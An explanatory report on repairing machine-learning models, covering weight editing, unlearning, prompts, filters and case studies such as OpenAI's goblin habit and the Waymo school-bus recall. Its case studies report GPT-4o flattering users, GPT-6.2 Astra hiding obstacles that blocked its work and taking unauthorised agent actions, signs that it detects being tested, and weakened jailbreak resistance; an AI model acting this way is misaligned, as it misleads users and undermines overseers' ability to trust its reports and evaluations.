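An answer is safer from negative flips if its margin is large, meaning the right class is well ahead of the runner-up. Adding new classes tends to shrink the margins of the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* counteracts this by adding a constant k to the logits of all the new classes during training. An old class's logit then has to be k further ahead of theirs to reach the same loss. When the developer removes k after training, the extra margin remains.

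In the main tests, the old model was trained on half the classes and the new one on all of them. The method combines the margin constant with distillation from two models, the old one and a separate new one trained in the ordinary way. Negative flips fell from 14.04% to 9.26% on CIFAR-100 and from 9.15% to 6.09% on ImageNet. The developer has to train the additional model and find a good value of k.

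Overall error on ImageNet hardly changed (32.9% before, 32.8% after) because improvement on the old classes was offset by more errors on the new ones. Error on the old classes fell from 28.4% to 24.7%. Since the test contained old and new classes equally often, error on the new classes must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives a rise of about 5 points. The method suits developers who care more about the old classes than the new ones.

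### Restricting what can change

Developers often expect less damage if they train fewer parameters. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, B and A have about 65,000 entries in total, compared with about 17 million in W.

This saves memory, but it doesn't reliably protect other answers. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematics, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. In Jin and Ren's experiments with the smaller FLAN-T5 model, LoRA lost 5.5% of its accuracy on old examples, compared with 3.3% for full fine-tuning, and fewer of its corrections lasted (67% versus 83%). The learning rate may explain part of that gap. LoRA limits the directions in which the parameters can move, but a large step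 in an allowed direction can still conflict with old examples.

Schumann and colleagues tried two even tighter restrictions. BitFit trains only the constants that a network adds in each layer, and IA³ trains only a few factors that scale its internal signals. On the banking questions, both restrictions weakened the update without protecting the old answers. Each produced more negative flips than full training from the same starting point and was more than a point less accurate.

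A restriction seems to work better when it targets the parameters that cause the damage. Han and colleagues changed one line of the optimiser so that it treats the output embeddings of tokens that are rare in the new data differently. In seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without harming the target task. The eighth setting was unstable. The change has to be in place during training, because repairing the embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the model had lost. For a given model, a developer can estimate the risk beforehand by counting the tokens that the correction data lacks.

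## When is another kind of repair better than changing the data?

Changing the data is slow because the developer has to find the examples, retrain the model and repeat the tests. A developer who needs a faster fix, or who no longer has the training data, can instead edit the model's weights directly, make the model unlearn bad examples, add an instruction to the system prompt, filter the outputs or withdraw the feature.

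### Editing one fact

Weight editing calculates new values for a small part of the model so that it gives a different answer about one fact. Most methods rely on the finding that some layers of a language model work like a lookup table. The layer turns the text into a key, a list of numbers that identifies the subject, and a weight matrix W turns the key into a value, which carries information about that subject. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the prompt "The president of the United States is" as an example:

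1. The developer runs the prompt and records the key k at the last word of the subject, "States".
2. Gradient descent finds a value v that makes the new answer as likely as possible.
3. The developer changes W so that it turns k into v but still turns other keys into nearly the same values as before.

The third step looks for the change Δ that minimises

λ₁ · ‖(W + Δ)k − v‖² + λ₂ · ‖ΔK₀‖²

where K₀ contains the keys of existing knowledge. The first term measures how far the new fact is from its target, and the second measures the side effects. Suppose W is a single number, the new fact has the key 1 and needs its value to rise by 1, and ten old facts have the key 0.2. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, the best Δ is 1 / (1 + 10 · 0.2²) = 0.71. The new fact gets 71% of the change it needs, and each old value shifts by 0.14. Raising λ₁ to 10 gives the new fact 96% of the change but shifts each old value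 by 0.19.

Researchers score an edit on reliability, generality and locality. Reliability measures whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" Generality measures whether it also gives that answer to a paraphrase, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Locality measures whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same, so it resembles retention.

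### Edits in realistic tests

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edits the way people use a model. It applied six editing methods to questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, one edit at a time. The average success rate was 38.5%, whereas earlier tests had commonly reported reliability scores of about 96%. Those tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it generated its own, and cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. This hid a common failure, in which an edited model gives the right answer and then keeps generating text. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". When Llama 3 8B was allowed to end its own answers, the success rate of ROME, a well-known editing method, fell from 95% to 48%.

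Edits also rarely carry over to questions that use the new fact as one step in a longer argument. A model edited to give a new answer for who is president may still name the previous president's spouse when asked who the president is married to. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes a consensus among researchers that this kind of generalisation is extremely poor. *CRANE* (2026) found further failures in models that reason about images and text before answering. Standard scores had missed these failures because they do not measure the reasoning.

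### What many edits do to a model

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row, and average success fell to 9.3%. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%, but on Llama 3 8B it preserved only 0.4% of unrelated answers. GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, preserved all unrelated answers but corrected only about 2% of the errors.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way changes to W add up. MEMIT, a popular method, calculates each edit without regard to earlier ones, so in the worst case the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit protects earlier edits, which slows the growth, but both methods failed after about 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues' own method sets W after each edit to what it would have been if the developer had calculated all the edits so far together, which puts a fixed limit on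 the total change.

After 10,000 edits with this method, Qwen3-8B still preferred the new answer for 91.3% of edited prompts. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 72.5% after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. But the edits carried over to only 49.0% of paraphrased prompts, and the test did not check whether the model would stop after the right answer. Locality was just 8.8%, though that number is hard to interpret. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) found that an unedited Llama 3 8B scored only about 18% on a similar test.

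Repairs can also damage a model without changing its MMLU score. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then asked it about facts that the edits had not touched. For each question, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after editing with MEMIT. It fell to 47.1% after gentle LoRA fine-tuning on one fact at a time, even though the MMLU score did not change. Data fixes applied as a long series of small fine-tuning repairs could do the same damage.

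A developer can't rely on published rankings of editing methods and has to test general abilities on the model in question. Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried fell to chance on MMLU, even though every edit counted as a success. One of them was AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, a model that MEMIT left mostly intact. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found the reverse with medical facts. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit preserved most general abilities, but Llama models edited with MEMIT produced nonsense and scored zero on school mathematics.

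Newer methods try to keep edits away from the weights that matter most. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a method, tested with up to 20,000 edits, that protects the strongest directions in each weight matrix because general abilities seem to depend on them. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits a separate memory for short word sequences. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

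### Making a model unlearn

Unlearning tries to turn a trained model into the one the developer would have got by training without certain examples, called the forget set. The retain set contains examples of what the model should keep. Tanno and colleagues' repair and LANCET both work this way. Removing the forget set's influence more aggressively usually damages more of what the model should keep.

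TOFU, a common benchmark, uses invented facts to make the ideal result measurable. It has 4,000 questions about 200 fictitious authors (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Can Agents Truly Forget?*). In one version, the model has to forget 200 of the questions and keep the other 3,800. According to *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the forget-quality score is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model's outputs with those of a model trained only on the retain set. A high value means that the test didn't detect a difference. The utility score is the harmonic mean of nine measures, so one very bad result lowers the whole score sharply.

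Some methods can now make a model forget specific data with little loss of utility. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, reports that a method called UNLEARN passed the forgetting threshold for every size of forget set while utility stayed close to its original level. But those forget sets were about invented authors, which are an easy case because little else in the model depends on them.

Real facts are harder to remove. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on questions that approach a forgotten fact from different directions. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of bad responses, cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 72% on direct questions but by only 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. The researchers found that existing methods struggle to combine thorough forgetting,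 resistance to attempts at recovery and good general reasoning.

Damage to knowledge the model should keep is also easy to miss. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites evidence that fixed benchmarks such as MMLU can overlook it. Making a model forget a wrong answer doesn't teach it the right one. In Lin and colleagues' tests, models replaced forgotten facts with invented ones instead of declining to answer.

### When only some of the bad examples are known

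Attribution rarely finds every faulty example. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) defines corrective unlearning as the problem of removing the effect of all the bad examples when the developer knows only a fraction of them. Retraining without the known examples is no longer the ideal solution, because the unknown ones are still in the data.

In one study, researchers corrupted image datasets in two ways. They added a small white patch to some pictures and gave them all the same wrong label, or they swapped labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Even when just 1% of the data was corrupted and 80% of the bad examples were known, retraining without the known ones did not remove the harm. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters most important to the known bad examples, removed the effect of the patch when only 10% of them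 were known, but noticeably lowered overall accuracy. It failed completely on the swapped classes.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) attributes such results to how regular the fault is. Random label errors left in the data mostly affect the mislabeled examples themselves, whereas a few remaining examples of a consistent pattern can teach the model the whole pattern again. REM first adds temporary neurons to the model, then makes its original part unlearn the known bad examples. Next it trains the enlarged model on all the data, sending all the known bad examples through the same group of new neurons. Unknown examples of the fault tend to use those neurons too, and the developer deletes the neurons at the end.

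The table shows averages for a small image classifier over three kinds of fault, with 10% to 100% of the bad examples known. Potion is a successor to Selective Synaptic Dampening.

| Repair | Corrupted inputs now right | Clean test inputs right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without known bad examples | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

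REM fixed far more errors than retraining did, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. All the experiments used image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a language model.

A developer who has lost the training data can still try the method in *Subtract the Corruption* by Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025). It needs only a small set of new examples with the same kind of fault. The developer briefly trains a copy of the model on them, which makes the fault worse, then moves the original parameters in the opposite direction:

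θ_repaired = θ − α · (θ_worse − θ)

### Instructions and output filters

A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. Adding an instruction to it takes minutes, and deleting the instruction restores the old behaviour. OpenAI, for example, used such an instruction to curb its models' habit of mentioning goblins. An instruction works only if the model follows it, and it can change unrelated answers because it is in every conversation. It may also be missing when customers write their own system prompts.

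The prompt can also supply missing facts. A retrieval system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) found that retrieval did far better than weight editing for large numbers of factual updates, though each answer took more computation. Even ordinary continued fine-tuning did better than advanced editing methods with the same amount of computation per answer.

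An output filter checks each answer and blocks or replaces it if it seems to contain the error. Zhang, for example, used a classifier to override answers to unanswerable questions. When the error is rare, a filter can block many more good answers than bad ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, and a filter catches 95% of bad answers but also blocks 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it blocks 95 bad ones and 999 good ones. Filters therefore work best on errors that software can recognise almost perfectly, such as a forbidden word.

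### Withdrawing the feature

In 2015, Google Photos labelled pictures of the software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using that label. This prevented the same offensive error, but the app could no longer find real gorillas.

The block remained in place for years after the incident. Google confirmed in 2018 that it also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to a Wired article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In 2023, The New York Times tested the app for *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons or monkeys, although the collection included pictures of all of them. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". An undated Museum of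 Failure page, *Google PHOTOS*, describes the block as still in place nearly a decade after the incident.

Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the training data had contained too few photographs of Black people, and blocking a word did not correct that. Years later, during internal testing, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, a fault Google had to fix before release. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that Apple's and Google's systems labelled dark-skinned characters "Animals", a word that the block did not cover. Apple's system had also given that label to a colleague's white children, so skin colour may not explain every case.

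Google says it has since diversified its image data. But the block prevents users from checking whether the app can now tell people from apes.

Blocking the gorilla label can still be the right choice. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, argued that people rarely need to label a gorilla, while labeling a person as one perpetuates a harmful stereotype. If one such error does as much harm as a million missing gorilla labels, the feature is worth restoring only if it correctly labels more than a million gorillas for every person it mislabels as a gorilla.

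### Choosing a repair

The times below are rough, and finding training examples or building a reliable filter can take much longer.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Main side effect | How to undo it | Does the cause remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change data and train | Hours to weeks | Whole behaviour | New errors elsewhere | Restore old model | No, if the fix covers enough examples |
| Edit weights | Minutes | One fact | Damage builds up over many edits | Restore old weights | Yes, in the data |
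| Unlearn | Hours | Topic or behaviour | Loss of related knowledge | Restore old weights | Yes, in the data |
| Add instruction | Minutes | Behaviour the model can change on request | Can affect any answer | Delete instruction | Yes |
| Filter outputs | Hours to days | Recognisable errors | Blocks good answers | Switch off filter | Yes |
| Withdraw feature | Minutes to hours | Everything the feature does | Loss of the feature | Switch feature back on | Yes |

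Changing the data is better for a broad error that would otherwise return in the next model, if the developer has time to test the result. Weight editing is suitable for correcting a few isolated facts when retrieval is impractical. Unlearning makes sense when the developer has identified a representative sample of the bad examples, but retraining without that sample would be too expensive or would leave the unidentified ones in the data.

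An instruction is worth trying first if the model can already avoid the error when asked. A filter is better if the error is serious and easy to recognise, because it can block the error even when the model still makes it. Withdrawing the feature is best when people can manage without it and a single mistake does great harm.

A developer can also use a quick repair, such as an instruction, filter or block, to protect users while preparing a data fix. The developer should then test the data fix with the quick repair switched off, since otherwise a good result could come from the quick repair.

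## What happened when developers repaired models already in use?

Developers publish far less about repairs to deployed models than researchers publish about experiments. OpenAI and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have each described removing training data to change one behaviour. OpenAI has also explained how it withdrew a bad update and reported what got better and worse between two versions of a model. Outside language models, a US regulator is checking whether a repair to Waymo's robotaxis worked.

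### OpenAI's goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company began checking for verbal tics after the model's launch in November 2025, when users complained that it was overfamiliar. No failed test had drawn attention to the habit. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked for the word to be included in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and the use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The company was not especially alarmed at the time. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so both words may still have been rare.

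Goblin mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response, on average, as the rest.

The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that reward signals score highly. The company compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creature words higher.

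That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI tracked the mention rate during training and found that it rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The company suspects a feedback loop in which the reward favoured some responses that mentioned creatures, the model produced more of them, and some of its responses then became SFT data, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing the two words. It also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

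The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't describe a training run that removed only the reward. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the recycled data, since either could have raised the rate both with and without the prompt.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so these changes came too late for that model. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Removing the Nerdy prompt had reduced the mentions where they were most common, but it did not change what GPT-5.5 learned.

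Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of six named creatures and all "other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. The ban is much broader than the fault, and the model has to judge relevance each time.

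The repair took away the Nerdy personality, which some people liked. A filter that only matches words could also delete good examples, such as a summary of a fantasy novel. OpenAI evidently checked how "frog" was used, but it doesn't report how many examples it removed, how many of those were harmless, or whether any other ability changed. It did publish a command that runs Codex without the goblin instructions, so anyone could measure the side effects of those instructions by running a set of coding tasks with and without them.

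The post also doesn't report how often a model trained on the filtered data mentions goblins. Bhalla and colleagues could measure how far their fixes reduced a goblin habit because they had planted it themselves. OpenAI says only that its changes made goblins less likely to appear too often or in the wrong places. A keyword filter might not achieve even that, as Rosser and Lee's attempt to remove bold text showed.

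### GPT-4o's flattery

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o too agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT‑4o update within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

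The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores on standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the update while the rest kept the old model, people seemed to like the update. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.

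Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error. Among other things, it measured how often users gave responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of rating. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training with that reward makes the model agree with users more often, and the resulting rise in ratings looks like an improvement in the test.

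OpenAI's early view of the cause was that several changes combined to produce the flattery, although each had looked beneficial individually. The model's training depends on a weighted sum of reward signals:

r = Σ wⱼ · rⱼ

where rⱼ is the score from signal j and wⱼ is its weight. Suppose the main signal puts an honest answer 0.2 points ahead of a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.15. With either new signal alone, the honest answer still wins by 0.05. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. Separate tests of the two changes would find nothing wrong, or at most a slightly smaller margin.

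OpenAI believes the new signals weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. It singles out the ratings as a likely contributor. User memory made the effect worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time.

The repair was much faster than a fix to the training data. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025, and by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

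A rollback has predictable side effects, since the old model's behaviour is already known. But it also removes whatever the update had improved, which here could include the work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI doesn't say how much users lost. It gives no sycophancy score for the update, the restored version or the update with the new system prompt, so readers can't tell how well the prompt worked as a stopgap.

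OpenAI said it was also changing its training, revising how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. It published this plan before it had results, and a reward based on long-term satisfaction could have its own biases.

### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's repair targeted an ability rather than a mistake. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot intended to publish the weights, the files that let anyone run and modify the model. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so Moonshot couldn't have relied on a rollback like the one for GPT-4o and made its changes before the release.

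Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot found the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the problem to security material in the general mid-training data and a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed the security data from both stages but kept the general coding tasks.

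Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores for both versions and two other models.

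| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points over Kimi K3's. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the new hacking ability must therefore have come from the remaining training or from security material that the filter missed. Rosser and Lee's coding-only model similarly showed behaviours that filtering was meant to remove.

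The effect on a single attempt may be larger than 9.5 points. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a success rate of p per attempt would solve this share of tasks within three attempts:

1 − (1 − p)³

The two scores would then correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt. These numbers are only illustrative because real tasks differ in difficulty, but they show how allowing several attempts can hide part of a repair's effect.

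According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to avoid having an open model extend the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks, which was a more modest goal than eliminating the ability. The company noted that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Removing the security data mattered by this standard, because K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test with the data but scored lower without it.

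Ordinary coding performance improved despite the removal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's own test of long coding projects, compared with 55.95% for Kimi K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

These scores rule out a collapse in coding ability, but not a smaller loss from removing the security data. K3.1 Pro had far more training than K3, which could easily hide a drop of a few points. The right comparison is with the version that kept the security data, but Maier mentions that comparison only for the hacking test.

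Damage is most likely in defensive work, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much of the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. Moonshot itself argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. A developer could measure this damage by testing how well both versions find and fix known flaws in a set of programs. It would also be useful to know how easily fine-tuning the published weights on security data could restore the missing skill.

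### Gains and losses in GPT-6.2 Astra

Some behaviours improved in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, while closely related ones got worse. It is a new version of a model rather than a targeted repair, so neither the gains nor the losses can be attributed to a particular change in the data.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model took fewer improper actions than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated workplaces, where the model acts as an agent with access to files, accounts and other tools. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access among the actions it looks for.

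In two other tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". For instance, an agent asked to update a budget from last month's invoices might return a finished-looking budget without warning that the invoices were missing. This can do more harm than an obvious failure because the user has no reason to check the work.

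OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, but a company that builds its own agent on the model would need to write and test similar instructions.

The same release included a more deliberate repair. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the model became less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it should refuse. Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly mitigated. As with Goodfire's repair of OLMo 2, the effect on harmless requests matters as much as the jailbreak score.

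The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. This weakens the evidence for the gain in simulated workplaces, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in a real office. A developer would then see fewer improper actions without any improvement for users.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's robotaxis sometimes drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one doing so. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* notes that the investigation also documented cases in Austin.

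Waymo attributed the error to its software. The cars could pass a bus after slowing down or stopping, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This suggests at least some had reacted to the bus and then wrongly decided to continue. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall on 10 December. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 3,067.

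The update did not end the violations. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March. The recall filing reported no collisions, and NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

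The update could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before the update and 30 in the nine school months that followed. Then 60% would have come after the update, although the monthly rate had halved, from 6.7 to 3.3. A growing fleet or closer attention from schools and police would also raise the later count. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, but the public can't calculate even a monthly rate, since Bot Mutiny reports that the total count is hidden.

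Waymo's figure has weaknesses too. It counts citations, and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving one if nobody records the violation or the police don't act on it. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

It is also unclear whether Waymo changed any training data. The reports describe a software update, which could mean a retrained model, a new hand-written rule or both. A rule that keeps the car stopped while a school bus's stop arm is out might work when the car recognises the arm, but it would not help when the car fails to recognise it. More training pictures of school buses could help with recognition. NHTSA's review of the later incidents may show whether the updated cars failed to recognise the stop arm or recognised it and didn't stay stopped.

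## How should a developer decide whether to release a fix?

A developer should decide what a fix has to achieve before making it, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing result afterwards. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering version of GPT-4o because its test results were good, even though some expert testers had doubts. After rolling it back, OpenAI committed to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test looks good.

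### Setting the terms in advance

The plan should describe the target error precisely enough for two people to agree on whether an answer shows it. It should also state the lowest acceptable success rate, the highest acceptable negative flip rate and any new error that would stop the release even if it occurred once. Comparing the harm from new errors with the harm from the errors corrected can help set the limit on negative flips. If the developer hopes to correct 180 errors and thinks a new error does twice as much harm as an old one, the fix has to cause fewer than 90 new errors.

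A single threshold for overall performance can miss a loss in one area if another area improves. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes a separate threshold for each kind of risk. In its example, a company uses a language model to write software and adopts a new version of the model only if more than 95% of the database code passes its tests, all structured output has the required format and no code fails a security check. In the paper's small manual trial, with 25 prompts and several Claude models, database and login code stayed stable between versions, but formatted output often changed. By the paper's own account, its thresholds were based on intuition.

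The developer should also settle how to grade the answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave. They wrote down their hypotheses beforehand and froze the instructions for the language model that graded the responses. A small change to those instructions could otherwise turn a failure into a pass.

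The developer needs to split the failure set into three parts. If a chatbot got 200 refund questions wrong, the developer might use 100 to find the cause, 50 to choose settings such as the learning rate, and the last 50 to judge the finished fix. Near-copies of a question should go in the same part, because otherwise the developer would effectively be judging the fix on questions they had already used. Zhang, for example, calibrated the override for unanswerable questions on held-out clusters of images. The regression tests need the same separation, especially if the developer also replays old examples during training.

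### Control retrainings

A fix can look successful even if the change to the data did nothing. The failure set contains only inputs that the old model got wrong, so a retrained model will get some of them right by luck. When Yan and colleagues trained two image classifiers on identical data, the second correctly classified about a quarter of the images that the first got wrong, assuming that their disagreements split evenly.

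To allow for this, the developer can train two kinds of control model: one on the unchanged data, and one on data in which the same number of randomly chosen examples are changed in the same way. The second kind shows the effect of simply having less or different data. That effect can be large. Rosser and Lee cut misaligned answers by about a quarter by removing a random half of their corrupted dataset. The numbers below are invented.

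| Retraining | Held-out failures corrected | Negative flips in 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | 6 of 50 | 80 |
| Random examples removed | 8 of 50 | 95 |
| Suspect examples removed | 35 of 50 | 120 |

Here the choice of examples explains most of the corrections but only about 25 of the 120 new errors. A better choice of examples would not prevent the rest, although continuing from the old model instead of retraining might. The controls help explain the damage, but users would get all 120 new errors, so the developer has to count all of them when deciding whether to release the fix. A single control run may be unusually good or bad, so it is better to train several of each kind if the budget allows.

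The easiest control is to run the old model twice. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with identical settings, and 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. The share was 2.4% to 2.8% when they changed the hardware, the number of GPUs or the software that ran the model. Tiny rounding differences can change an answer even when the model always picks the most likely token. At a rate of 1.3%, an unchanged model would produce about 65 negative flips in a test of 10,000 inputs, assuming half the changes go from right to wrong.

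### How much testing is enough?

Finding no damage in a small test is weak evidence. If a fix damages a share p of all inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen inputs show no damage is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 inputs the bound is 5.8%, so a fix that changes no answers in the test could still change more than one in 20 in real use. For larger tests the bound is close to 3/n, so ruling out damage above 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs if none are damaged, 4,700 if one is, and 6,300 if two are. These numbers hold only if the inputs are a random sample of real use.

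McNemar's test checks whether a net gain could be luck. It uses only the inputs on which one model is right and the other wrong. For the fix with 180 positive and 120 negative flips, the statistic is

(180 − 120)² / (180 + 120) = 12

If flips were equally likely in both directions, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5% of tests and 12 in about 0.05%, so the net gain is unlikely to be due to chance. With 700 positive and 640 negative flips, the net gain would still be 60, but the statistic would be only 2.7. A high value doesn't show that the change to the data caused the gain, because random variation in retraining could also produce a high value. The statistic also doesn't measure how harmful the 120 new errors are.

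Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test to look for harm. With about 20,000 test questions, they could attribute a drop of 0.3 percentage points in a 70-billion-parameter model to a real loss of quality. To shorten the test, they ran the 8-billion-parameter model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 questions and left out the 5,604 whose answers never flipped between right and wrong. This nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two compression methods. The shortcut is riskier for a data fix because compression shifts all outputs slightly, whereas new training data can reverse an answer that the old model gave confidently every time.

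### Where to look for damage

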